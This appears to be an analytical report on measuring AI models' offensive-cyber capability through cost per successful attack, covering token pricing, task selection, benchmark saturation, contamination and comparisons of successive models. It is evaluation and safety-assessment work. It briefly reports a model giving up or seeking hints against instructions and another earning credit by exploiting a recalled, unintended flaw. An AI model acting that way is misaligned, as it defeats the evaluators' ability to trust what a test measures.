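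Even after a model is released, an evaluator who tests it with its safeguards off and applies the public version's price is assuming that the price also holds for the tested version. The resulting figure is still useful for tracking the cost of the model's work, but an attacker may not be able to buy that version at that price.

### AISI's comparison with open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones of roughly similar ability. A 100-million-token run on one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. AISI estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

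Because the number of tokens was the same, these differences come from the price lists and from the mix of new, cached and output tokens. The average price per million tokens works out to 85 cents for the Opus models, 46 cents for GLM-5.2 and 1.2 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The costs compared here are per run, so a low cost means little if the attack never succeeds. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

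AISI also compared costs on shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt:

| Pair of models | Closed model, cost per task | Open-weight model, cost per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

Choosing only these tasks removes the cost of failed runs. When every run succeeds, the cost per success equals the cost per run. The comparison then depends only on token prices and token use, and it avoids the large uncertainty that rare successes cause in other estimates.

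The two sets of results together give a rough idea of token use. GLM-5.2 was 1.8 times cheaper than Opus 4.6 for the same number of tokens but 2.5 times cheaper on the tasks that both always solved, so it probably used about a quarter fewer tokens on those tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 for the same number of tokens but only 45 times cheaper on the tasks, which suggests that it used about 60% more. These estimates assume that the mix of cached and new tokens was similar in both kinds of test. The models' tokenizers also differ, so the token counts don't correspond to the same amounts of text.

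This approach is limited because it keeps only tasks that are easy for both models. The open-weight models may fail more often on harder tasks and lose part of their advantage. If GLM-5.2's runs cost $46 and Opus 4.6's cost $85, GLM-5.2 needs to succeed at least 54% as often as Opus 4.6 to match its cost per success. DeepSeek V4-Pro needs to succeed only 1.4% as often as Opus 4.5, but it won't reach even that rate on tasks it can't do.

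In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 solved some short tasks but none of the multi-stage operations in CyScenarioBench, so it has no cost per success on that suite, however cheap its tokens are. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but then failed to complete the remaining steps. Opus 4.6 performed better on the same suite.

AISI notes that the real computing costs may differ from its figures, because it used the prices advertised by the models' own developers but didn't run the open-weight models on those developers' services. A user who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware pays for machines and electricity instead of tokens. The $1.19 is the cost at one company's advertised rates, which that company can raise, and other hosts may charge more or less.

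### What evaluators usually leave out

The token bill is only part of what an attack costs. Building a good harness takes skilled work, which the published costs of test runs normally exclude. Irregular notes that an attacker who invests in tools and infrastructure beforehand may pay less per attack than its own tests suggest, while one who cannot reproduce the harness will pay more. The initial expense matters less the more often the attacker uses the harness. A $20,000 harness adds $2,000 to the cost of each success if there are ten, but only $20 if there are a thousand.

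Infrastructure usually adds little to the cost of running an expensive model, but it can exceed the token cost of a cheap one. OpenAI charges $3.60 for ten hours of a computing environment with 4 gigabytes of memory. That would add about 4% to an $85 run with Opus 4.6, but it is three times the token cost of a $1.19 run with DeepSeek V4-Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge another $10 per thousand web searches. Evaluators also pay to run the simulated target, but this should not count toward the cost of an attack because real victims run their own computers.

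In a test with a flag, checking whether the model succeeded costs almost nothing. In a search for unknown flaws, the model may report flaws that do not exist, so somebody has to check each report. If each check takes half an hour at $100 an hour and one report in ten is real, checking adds $500 per real flaw. If five in ten of a new model's reports are real, that falls to $100. The token bill would not show this saving, even though it could be the most valuable improvement between the two generations.

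Leaving out human labour can also make progress look faster than it is. In the first example, the cost per success fell from $50 to $16, or 68%. If each success also requires $100 of human work with either model, the full cost falls from $150 to $116, or only 23%. But if the newer model needs less supervision, the full cost may fall faster than the token cost. Irregular asks evaluators to include human help in the spending they report for unsolved tasks. Including it for solved tasks too would show how much the full cost fell.

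Access to a restricted model is harder to price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but the model's safeguards send many security requests to a less capable model. Security teams can apply through a verification program for fuller abilities on Claude Mythos 5.2 and some other models. The cost of a test with safeguards off doesn't include the work of getting approved.

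### Reporting dollars, tokens and compute together

Irregular recommends reporting token counts beside dollar costs, or repeating tests regularly, because a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 a year later. If the evaluator reports new input, cached input and output tokens separately, readers can apply any price list to an old test, including one published after the test. A single total is much less useful, because the 10.1 million tokens in the hypothetical run cost $3.94 with GPT-5.2-Codex if 9.5 million are cached, but $18.90 if none are.

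Token counts are still an imperfect measure of efficiency, because one model can use far more computing per token than another. In the first example, the price per token doubled. If it doubled only because the developer raised its profit margin, the constant-price figure is right, and the new model needs 16% as much computing per success. If it doubled because each token takes twice as much computing, the new model needs 32% as much. The dollar figures and token counts are the same in both cases, so only a measure of computing can distinguish them.

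For open-weight models, a rough estimate of computing commonly assumes that each token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter (the internal numbers the model uses for that token). Suppose a model with 40 billion active parameters processes 2 million tokens per successful attack, and one with 400 billion processes 500,000. The smaller model processes four times as many tokens but uses only 40% as much computing. The estimate should exclude most of the work for cached tokens, which the model has already processed, and add some for very long records.

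However, a compute figure cannot replace a dollar figure. Developers can find ways to run the same model on fewer machines, but they may not pass the saving on to customers. OpenAI says it made its systems generate tokens more than 20% faster by distributing the work better among its processors. An attacker who buys tokens benefits from such a change only if the price falls, while one who runs an open-weight model on rented hardware benefits directly from similar improvements.

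The main obstacle is that developers of closed models rarely publish how much compute each token takes. Outside evaluators can record tokens and dollars but can't reliably infer compute from them, since the price also reflects competition and profit. A developer could help without disclosing the size of its models by publishing the ratio of a new model's compute per successful attack to its predecessor's on the same tasks.

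## How the choice of tasks changes the comparison

A new model can be better than its predecessor at every task in a test and still have a higher average cost per success. Suppose an evaluator gives each model 20 runs at each of two tasks. For both models, a run costs $2 on task A and $10 on task B.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Task A: successes in 20 runs | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) |
| Task A: cost per success | $4 | $2.50 |
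| Task B: successes in 20 runs | 0 | 1 (5%) |
| Task B: cost per success | None | $200 |
| Average cost per success over solved tasks | $4 | $101.25 |
| All spending divided by all successes | $24 | $14.12 |

The average over solved tasks rises 25-fold because the new model solved a harder task, B, so its average includes the cost of B. The old model's attempts at B also cost $200, but its average excludes them because none succeeded. If the new model's one successful run at B had failed, its average would have been $2.50.

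The pooled cost per success is all spending divided by all successes, so it includes what both models spent on failed attempts at B. Each model spent $240, so the one with more successes has the lower cost per success.

It isn't always clear which tasks a published figure includes. OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex's cost per success on Irregular's short challenges as the cost "for solved challenges". If the figure leaves out challenges the model never solved, the same problem can arise even with pooling. In the example, pooling only the tasks each model solved gives $4 for the old model and $14.12 for the new one.

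A more recent comparison has the same uncertainty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Irregular's estimate that, across all its benchmarks and at equal token prices, Astra's successes cost about a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34, so Astra solved at least 52 that Sol did not. If the estimate leaves out unsolved challenges, the cost probably fell by more than a factor of three on the challenges both models solved.

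### When pooling misleads

A pooled figure depends on how many runs each task gets. If the old model makes 100 runs at A and 20 at B, its pooled cost per success is $8. If the new model makes 20 runs at A and 100 at B, its pooled cost per success is about $50. The new model looks six times as expensive, although it is better on both tasks. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

In practice, the mix of tasks could easily differ between models. An evaluator who stops testing a task once the result is precise enough will give a strong model few runs on the tasks it has mastered and many on those it rarely solves. The solution is to calculate the success rate and the cost per run separately for each task, then give each task the same weight for both models.

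Equal weights don't always prevent the problem if the new model also spends more on hard tasks. Suppose the cost per success falls from $4 to $2 on task A, where both models succeed in half their runs. On task B, the old model spends $10 a run and succeeds 5% of the time, while the new one spends $100 a run and succeeds 60% of the time. The cost per success on B falls from $200 to $167. But the pooled cost per success rises from about $22 to $92, because more than half of the new model's successes come from the expensive task.

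### How an average hides hard targets

If every run costs the same amount, *c*, the pooled cost per success is *c* divided by the average success rate. The average of the individual tasks' costs is *c* multiplied by the average of 1/*p*, which is larger whenever the success rates differ. For two tasks with success rates *p* and *q*, the average rate multiplied by the average of the reciprocals is:

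(*p* + *q*)/2 × (1/*p* + 1/*q*)/2 = (2 + *p*/*q* + *q*/*p*)/4

A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, so the result is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the two rates are the same.

The pooled cost per success can be much lower than the average of the costs for individual targets. Suppose each run costs $10, and a model succeeds on 50% of runs against one target and 1% against another. The costs per success for the individual targets are $20 and $1,000, which average $510, while the pooled cost is $39. The pooled cost applies to an attacker who divides runs equally between the targets and will accept a success against either. Nearly all of that attacker's successes will be against the easy target. An attacker who is assigned one of the two at random should expect to pay $510 for a success.

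*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines how differences in success rate between problems affect the results of repeated attempts. The chance that a model has not yet solved a given problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But across many problems, the average share left unsolved can shrink much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, if enough of the problems have success rates close to zero.

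If a model has a 50% chance of success at every task in a set, only 0.1% of the tasks remain unsolved after ten runs at each. If the success rates are instead spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average is still 50%, but the unsolved share after *k* runs is 1/(*k* + 1), or 9% after ten. The pooled cost is two runs per success in both cases. But in the second case, the average number of runs needed to solve a task is infinite, because some tasks have success rates near zero. In a real test, a few of the hardest tasks would largely determine that average.

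A small rise in the average success rate can hide a large gain for attackers who retry. Suppose a new model raises the success rate from 0% to 2% on half the tasks and changes nothing else. The average rises by only one percentage point, but an attacker who runs the model 100 times on each task would solve about 87% of the tasks that the previous model could not do at all.

### Comparing matched tasks

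The most direct remedy is to compare the models on matched tasks and report each task separately. In the first example, the cost per success on task A fell from $4 to $2.50, and task B went from no successes to one in 20 runs. These two results describe the change better than either average does.

An evaluator who keeps only the tasks that both models solved will leave out task B, even though solving it may be the most important part of the improvement. AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models was even stricter, using only tasks that both models always solved.

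Keeping only the tasks that both models solved also favours the older model. Suppose the older model has a true success rate of 2% on many tasks. In 20 runs at each, it will solve about a third of them at least once, and its measured rate on those will be at least 5%. Its measured cost per success on those tasks will therefore be at most 40% of the true cost. The selection lowers the measured cost less for a new model that succeeds more often, so the measured improvement will be too small. It is better to keep every task and give a lower bound on the cost per success for tasks a model never solved.

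If readers need a single number, the evaluator can add up the cost of one success on each matched task, much as statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every year. Expensive tasks dominate this total. If one task falls from $4 to $2 and another from $200 to $190, the total falls by only 6%. The geometric mean of the two price ratios gives a 31% fall because it weights the tasks equally. The total is more useful for an attacker who needs both successes, and the geometric mean is a better summary of progress on a typical task.

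Weighting tasks by their value to an attacker can also put most of the weight on a few tasks. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model. It was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts, but another may have exploited 11, so Mythos Preview's lead in the number of contracts exploited could be as small as 9%.

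Another approach avoids averages by counting how many tasks have a cost per success within a given budget:

| Budget per success | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0 of 2 tasks | 1 of 2 |
| $5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| $200 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The new model is at least as good at every budget, and solving a harder task can only improve its score. With more tasks, the evaluator could plot each model's success rate against budget and find the budget at which it solves half the tasks.

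When there are too many tasks to list, evaluators often group them by difficulty. Irregular did this for Sol and Astra on the same snapshot of FrontierCyber:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is largest on the easy challenges, which the overall result of 34 against 86 does not show. But the difficulty labels are predictions, and they don't match what was difficult for the models, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. The cost per success might therefore be lower for "hard" challenges than for "easy" ones.

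### OpenAI's growing cyber range

OpenAI's tests on simulated networks show how much a changing task set can affect a score. The set grew from 2 scenarios to 5 in August 2025, then to 9, 11 and 15 by February 2026. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 81.8% of the scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 72.7%. Two months later, it reported 60% and 53.3% for the same models. The scores fell because OpenAI had added four scenarios and both models failed all of them.

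| Model | Original 11 scenarios | Four added scenarios | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 9 (60%) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | Not fully tested | 7 (47%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 8 (53%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 12 (80%) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10 | 1 | 11 (73%) |

On matched scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed more than the model that scored 81.8% in December, by 10 to 9 on the original set and by 12 to 9 on the full one. Comparing that 81.8% with GPT-5.3-Codex's 80% from February would suggest no progress, because the two percentages come from different sets. GPT-5.4 passed the same ten of the original 11 scenarios as GPT-5.3-Codex, so its lower overall score comes entirely from one of the added scenarios.

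OpenAI did not fully test GPT-5.2 Thinking on the four added scenarios. Preliminary testing suggested the model would be unlikely to pass them, so OpenAI counted them as failures and described its 47% score as a lower bound. Passing all four would have raised the score to 73%.

An earlier table from November 2025 has similar gaps. OpenAI listed nine scenarios for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which passed six, failed one, partly completed one and did not attempt one. OpenAI gave no overall rate. The rate would have been 67% if everything but a pass counted as a failure, 75% if the unattempted scenario were excluded, and 81% if the partial result also received half credit. In December, the partial result became a failure and the unattempted scenario became a pass.

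Adding tasks also affects the cost per success. If every scenario gets the same number of runs at the same cost, expanding a set of 11 with four that a model never solves raises the model's pooled cost per success by 36%. Counting scenarios as failures without running them lowers the success rate but adds no spending, so the untested model would look cheaper than one that had tried the same scenarios and failed.

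ExploitGym has also changed. In Wang and colleagues' two-hour runs, GPT-5.5 exploited 13.4% of the original 898 flaws. OpenAI later tested Sol and Astra on an updated version with 869 flaws, no time limit and no internet connection, so Sol's 30.3% on that version is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 13.4%. The number of flaws is probably the least important difference, because removing 29 flaws would have raised GPT-5.5's score to only 13.8% even if it had failed on all of them.

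### Saturated tests

Evaluators add harder tasks because older tests become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI's original cyber range scenarios were nearly saturated. Leaving Leaked Token aside, which OpenAI altered between releases, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 passed all of them.

By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both its contest challenges and CVE-Bench as saturated. Retiring saturated tests makes sense for deciding whether a new model is dangerous, but it breaks the series of comparisons between generations. To continue the series, an evaluator has to run at least one older model on the new tests, as OpenAI did with Sol.

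The replacement tests can also saturate quickly. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no public test of exploit development had been hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic first announced its results, and they welcomed ExploitBench as a harder one. Mythos Preview took full control of the target program on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, and no other model did so on any of them in the standard harness. Less than four months later, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench.

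Saturation limits how much progress a test can show. If the cost per run stays the same, the cost per success falls only when the success rate rises. Going from an 80% success rate to 100% cuts the cost per success by 20%, so that is the most a test can show if models already succeed 80% of the time, compared with 95% if they start at a 5% success rate.

The scores that OpenAI published at Astra's launch and in its system card show the effect of this ceiling:

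| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.4 times | 3.3 times |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% | 3.4 times | 8.7 times |
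| Sandbox Bench | 4.5% | 45.5% | 10 times | 22 times |

Astra's success rate was from 8% to ten times higher than Sol's, depending on the test. The ceiling on success rates explains part of this range, since the largest increases are on the tests where Sol did worst. The modest increase on ExploitGym must have another explanation, because Astra had room to improve much more there.

A test can also have a hidden ceiling below 100% if some of its tasks are impossible or its success check is unreliable. In SEC-Bench Pro, models try to find flaws in the software that runs web page code. OpenAI found that the public version of the check did not reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw, which limited the score a model could reach. OpenAI improved the check before testing Astra.

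### Contaminated tests

A test is contaminated if a model has seen the tasks or their solutions in its training data. The model may then succeed by remembering an answer. Public tests based on old flaws are especially prone to contamination, because researchers often publish detailed accounts of a flaw after it is fixed.

OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated Astra's score on ExploitBench. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but it received full credit after recalling a different known flaw and using that one to take control.

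Cheng and colleagues describe a very different result for the same flaw. Mythos Preview built an attack that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known ones were unreliable. One of ExploitBench's creators had privately discussed the same approach with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex. No public information about this method was available, so the model is unlikely to have recalled it. An attack recalled from memory gets the same score as one the model worked out itself, but evaluators can tell which it was by reading the records of the runs.

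Contamination usually favours the newer model, because its training data extends to a later date and may include more published solutions. It can also lower the cost per success without changing the success rate. Suppose an attack costs $50 to work out but only $5 to reproduce if the model has memorised it. If the older model has memorised none of the attacks, and the newer one has memorised half but is otherwise no better, the average cost falls by 45%, from $50 to $27.50.

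Correcting older models' scores but not newer ones can exaggerate progress. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows scores on Cybench, a set of 40 contest challenges, rising from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Some of the older models' scores had been lowered because of contamination. If any of the newer scores need the same correction, the true rise is smaller.

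There are two main ways to avoid contamination. One is to keep the tasks private, as Irregular does with its short challenges, which it also designs not to overlap with public ones. The drawback is that outsiders can't inspect them. The other is to use flaws that became public after the models' training data ended, as Cheng and colleagues did with their 12 smart contracts and OpenAI did with its June–August 2026 version of ExploitBench. Such a set doesn't stay clean for long, because if OpenAI used it again for a model trained in 2027, that model might have seen the solutions while Sol and Astra had not.

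### What the two ExploitBench results show

On the original ExploitBench, Astra's 100% means that at least one of its five attempts at each flaw took full control of the program, though not always through the intended flaw. Sol's 78.5% includes partial credit, so Sol could have fully exploited as many as 32 of the 41 flaws, or none if it came close on every one. The 21.5-point gap is therefore not a difference in the rate of successful attacks. It could also be larger or smaller than Astra's real advantage, because contamination may have raised Astra's score and the 100% ceiling may have hidden some of its lead.

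The newer version gives a clearer comparison. It contains 20 serious flaws, and a model succeeds only by taking full control. OpenAI's main results are 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol, a sevenfold difference. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a 300-turn limit caused Sol's low score, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. That reduces Astra's advantage to 3.4 times, so the turn limit accounted for about half of the apparent sevenfold improvement.

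OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test conditions. Any such flaws would lower both scores but leave their ratio unchanged. If only 12 flaws were exploitable, Astra's success rate on those would be 65% and Sol's would be 19%, still a ratio of 3.4. If the two models' runs cost the same, Astra's cost per success would be about 70% lower than Sol's.

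Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, but the two versions use different flaws and different scoring, so the fall does not measure contamination. A cleaner estimate of contamination would use the same scoring on old and new flaws of similar difficulty.

Fresh tests also tend to be small, because it takes time for suitable flaws to appear. With only 20 flaws, the choice of flaws alone could move Astra's 39% by up to about 20 percentage points in either direction. Sandbox Bench has 22 targets, and all but one of its flaws were previously unknown. SRE-Bench has 262 programs to analyse, but its developers derived them from only 19 originals. A model that understands one version of a program may find the others easier, so the 262 results contain less information than results from 262 unrelated tasks would.

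### What cost can show at the ceiling

Two models that solve every task on every run have the same success rate, but their costs can still differ. Suppose an old model always needs $10 to solve a task and a new one always needs $2. Both score 100% with a spending limit of $20 per run, but if the limit is $5, the old model scores zero and the new one still scores 100%. When both models score 100%, an evaluator can make the test useful again by lowering the limit until their success rates differ, or by reporting the cost.

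For example, OpenAI reports that Astra reached 99.2% on SRE-Bench within four attempts, using about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol. That works out to about a sixth as many per solved task. The next model can hardly improve on 99.2%, but it could still use fewer tokens.

A perfect score on ExploitBench can also hide differences in reliability, since one success in five attempts earns full credit. Astra reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so varying the effort revealed no weakness. The average success rate and the cost of each run would be more informative.

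On a saturated test, cost can understate or overstate progress. If the tasks are very easy, much of the remaining cost may come from reading the instructions and running a few necessary commands, which even a much better model can't avoid. If the tasks are old and public, a lower cost may mean only that the new model remembers more of the answers. Measuring the cost on a few fresh tasks of similar difficulty would help separate better memory from greater skill.

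## What the published record of successive models shows

Irregular tested seven OpenAI models between December 2025 and September 2026, but only the first two have a published cost per success in dollars. For the other five, Irregular and OpenAI either compare the cost with the previous model's or don't mention it. The table gives each model's results as first published. Success rates and dollar costs are for Irregular's short challenges and are listed in the order vulnerability research, network attack and evasion (avoiding detection).

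| Model | Date | Conditions | Success rates | CyScenarioBench | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 11 Dec 2025 | First version of the suite; GPT-5 prices | 83%, 100%, 73% | 1 solved (reported later) | $10.80, $3.70, $12.90 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 Dec 2025 | Medium and hard challenges only | 80%, 79%, 49% | None solved | $5.90, $32.80, $17.90 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | Different harness; web search; restarted after giving up | 72%, 86%, 53% | None solved | Not given |
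| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Early 2026 | 22 medium and hard challenges | 73%, 88%, 48% | 11%; 5 of 11 solved | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | All challenges solved at least once | 92%, 98%, 54% | 26%; 7 of 11 solved | Lower than GPT-5.4's, by a factor of 2.7 on CyScenarioBench |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 22 medium and hard challenges | 91%, 98%, 56% | 28%; 7 of 11 solved | Similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher |
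| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 22 challenges; no public internet | 100%, 100%, 52% | 59%; 9 of 10 solved | About a third of Sol's at equal token prices |

Readers need both Irregular's and OpenAI's documents to find these costs. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex gives only success rates, and the dollar figures are in OpenAI's card. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a "lower cost per success" than GPT-5.4 on the long scenarios, and OpenAI gives the size of the reduction, a factor of 2.7. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular compares the cost with GPT-5.5's, but OpenAI's summary of the same tests omits the comparison.

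### A ninefold rise in one week

OpenAI's December 2025 results for GPT-5.2 Thinking and, within a week, GPT-5.2-Codex reveal little about how the two models compare, because the models faced different challenges. OpenAI reported GPT-5.2 Thinking's results on the first version of the suite and GPT-5.2-Codex's on medium and hard challenges only. Between the two reports, the cost per success apparently rose from $3.70 to $32.80 in network attacks and fell from $10.80 to $5.90 in vulnerability research.

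Multiplying each cost per success by the success rate gives a rough cost per run:

| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability research | $9.00 | $4.70 |
| Network attack | $3.70 | $25.90 |
| Evasion | $9.40 | $8.80 |

Most of the rise in the cost per successful network attack therefore comes from runs that cost seven times as much. The lower success rate adds only a factor of 1.3. Harder challenges probably take more turns, and a failed run can continue for all 1,000 turns. These estimates assume that the costs and success rates cover the same runs, which is uncertain because both sets of costs are for solved challenges.

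The two sets of costs may also use different price lists. GPT-5.2 Thinking's costs assume GPT-5's prices. If OpenAI charged 40% more for GPT-5.2 on every kind of token, and GPT-5.2-Codex's costs use its own list prices, the figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking should be 40% higher, at about $15.10, $5.20 and $18.10. The improvement in vulnerability research then grows from a factor of 1.8 to 2.6, and the apparent rise in the cost of evasion disappears.

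The drop in the cost of vulnerability research is the most interesting of the three changes, because GPT-5.2-Codex achieved it on a harder selection of challenges. Part of the saving may come from context compaction, which Irregular switched on for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI doesn't mention compaction in describing Irregular's test of GPT-5.2 Thinking.

Irregular tested both models again in February 2026, this time in the same harness. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded in 100% of its network runs and GPT-5.2-Codex in 68%. GPT-5.2-Codex therefore seems to have been less reliable at network attacks, which would make each of its successes about 1.5 times as expensive if the runs cost the same. This explains only a small part of the ninefold rise. Neither company published the costs of the February runs, which would have allowed a proper comparison.

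### One model, two sets of scores

Irregular has now tested four of the seven models on its short challenges at least twice. In each column, the rates are for vulnerability research, network attack and evasion:

| Model | First published | Published with a later model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 83%, 100%, 73% | 80%, 100%, 53% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 80%, 79%, 49% | 75%, 68%, 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92%, 98%, 54% | 92%, 100%, 54% |
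| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91%, 98%, 56% | 85%, 94%, 51% |

The largest change is in GPT-5.2 Thinking's evasion score, which fell from 73% to 53%. Irregular may have left out the easy challenges in the second test or used a different harness from the one in December, and either could lower the score. If the average run still cost $9.40, the cost per success would rise from $12.90 to about $17.80, which is almost the same as GPT-5.2-Codex's. An evaluator could therefore have reported either a 39% rise between the two models or no change, depending on which test of the older model it used.

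GPT-5.2-Codex's network score fell by 11 percentage points, although Irregular probably used the same medium and hard challenges both times. Sol's scores fell by four to six points in every field. Changes this large in a single model are a useful baseline for judging differences between models. If a new model scores five points higher than its predecessor did months earlier, the difference may have nothing to do with the new model.

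GPT-5.3-Codex is the clearest case of a changed baseline. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding harness, with a web search tool, while the two older models ran in Irregular's harness. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.3-Codex often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and that Irregular then made it continue. Its success rate in network attacks was 86%, against 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but these differences may have raised its cost per run. If its runs cost more than about 1.3 times as much as GPT-5.2-Codex's, its cost per success went up.

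Irregular judged GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to the older GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking, which fits the scores. It did better than GPT-5.2-Codex in network attacks, slightly worse in vulnerability research and about the same in evasion. GPT-5.2 Thinking equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three fields.

The next assessment, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, describes a "meaningful increase across most task categories". But GPT-5.4's scores of 73%, 88% and 48% are all lower than the 80%, 100% and 53% that GPT-5.2 Thinking achieved in February. The clear improvement was on CyScenarioBench, where OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 solved five scenarios and GPT-5.2 solved one. Irregular's description may rest on details of the runs that the averages don't show, or the challenges may have changed again.

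Since Irregular dropped the easy evasion challenges, every success rate on evasion has been between 48% and 56%, from GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025 to GPT-6 Astra nine months later. The cost of evasion may still have fallen a lot in that time, but success rates don't measure cost, and the last published dollar figure for evasion is GPT-5.2-Codex's $17.90.

### GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5

The comparison between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is the first in the series with both a success rate and a cost ratio for the same set of tasks. OpenAI reports that on CyScenarioBench the average success rate rose from 9% to 26%, a factor of 2.9, and the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. If cost per success is total spending divided by the number of successes, the average run cost about 7% more, and the saving came from the higher success rate.

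GPT-5.4's own card gives its success rate as 11%. With that figure, the success rate rose by a factor of only 2.4, and the average run must have become about 12% cheaper. Whether a run became cheaper or more expensive therefore depends on whether GPT-5.4's success rate is taken as 9% or 11%.

List prices doubled between these two models. If Irregular calculated costs from list prices, a run that cost about as much in dollars used about half as many tokens, and the cost per success at constant prices fell by a factor of about 5.4. An attacker paying list prices would have seen the cost per success fall by a factor of 2.7.

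This comparison probably rests on a small number of successes. If Irregular ran each of the 11 scenarios ten times, GPT-5.4 succeeded about 10 times and GPT-5.5 about 29 times. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in cost per success would then run from about 1.4-fold to about 5-fold. That would still be evidence of a real improvement, but a weak basis for estimating how fast costs are falling.

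On the short challenges, OpenAI says only that GPT-5.5's cost per success was significantly lower. Its higher success rates alone would have reduced the cost by about 21% in vulnerability research and 10% or 11% in the other two fields. If the cost fell by more than that, the runs also became cheaper, despite the higher token prices.

No earlier pair of models can be usefully compared by cost per success on CyScenarioBench. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on it, so neither had a cost per success. Irregular found that GPT-5.2-Codex could perform the individual techniques but could not reliably put them in order and adapt when something failed. Its cost for a complete operation was therefore undefined, although in the same week its cost for a single step was between $5.90 and $32.80.

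### FrontierCyber's moving targets

FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real products, has existed for only two published comparisons, and Sol's results differ greatly between them:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.5, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 (7%) | 5 of 44 (11%) | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 5 of 80 (6%) | 10 of 77 (13%) | 15% | 30% |
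| Hard | 3 of 69 (4%) | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 11 of 205 (5%) | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The July figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which explains that the number of challenges varied because some devices were not available for every model. This makes the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Sol slightly uneven. For example, Sol attempted three fewer Elite challenges, and no model has solved any Elite challenge.

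Sol solved 19 challenges in July and 34 in September, while the set grew by 29. If Irregular had only added challenges and kept Sol's old results, Sol would have solved 15 of the 29 additions, or 52%, compared with 10% of the original set. That is unlikely, so Irregular probably also replaced some challenges, repeated some runs or changed the harness.

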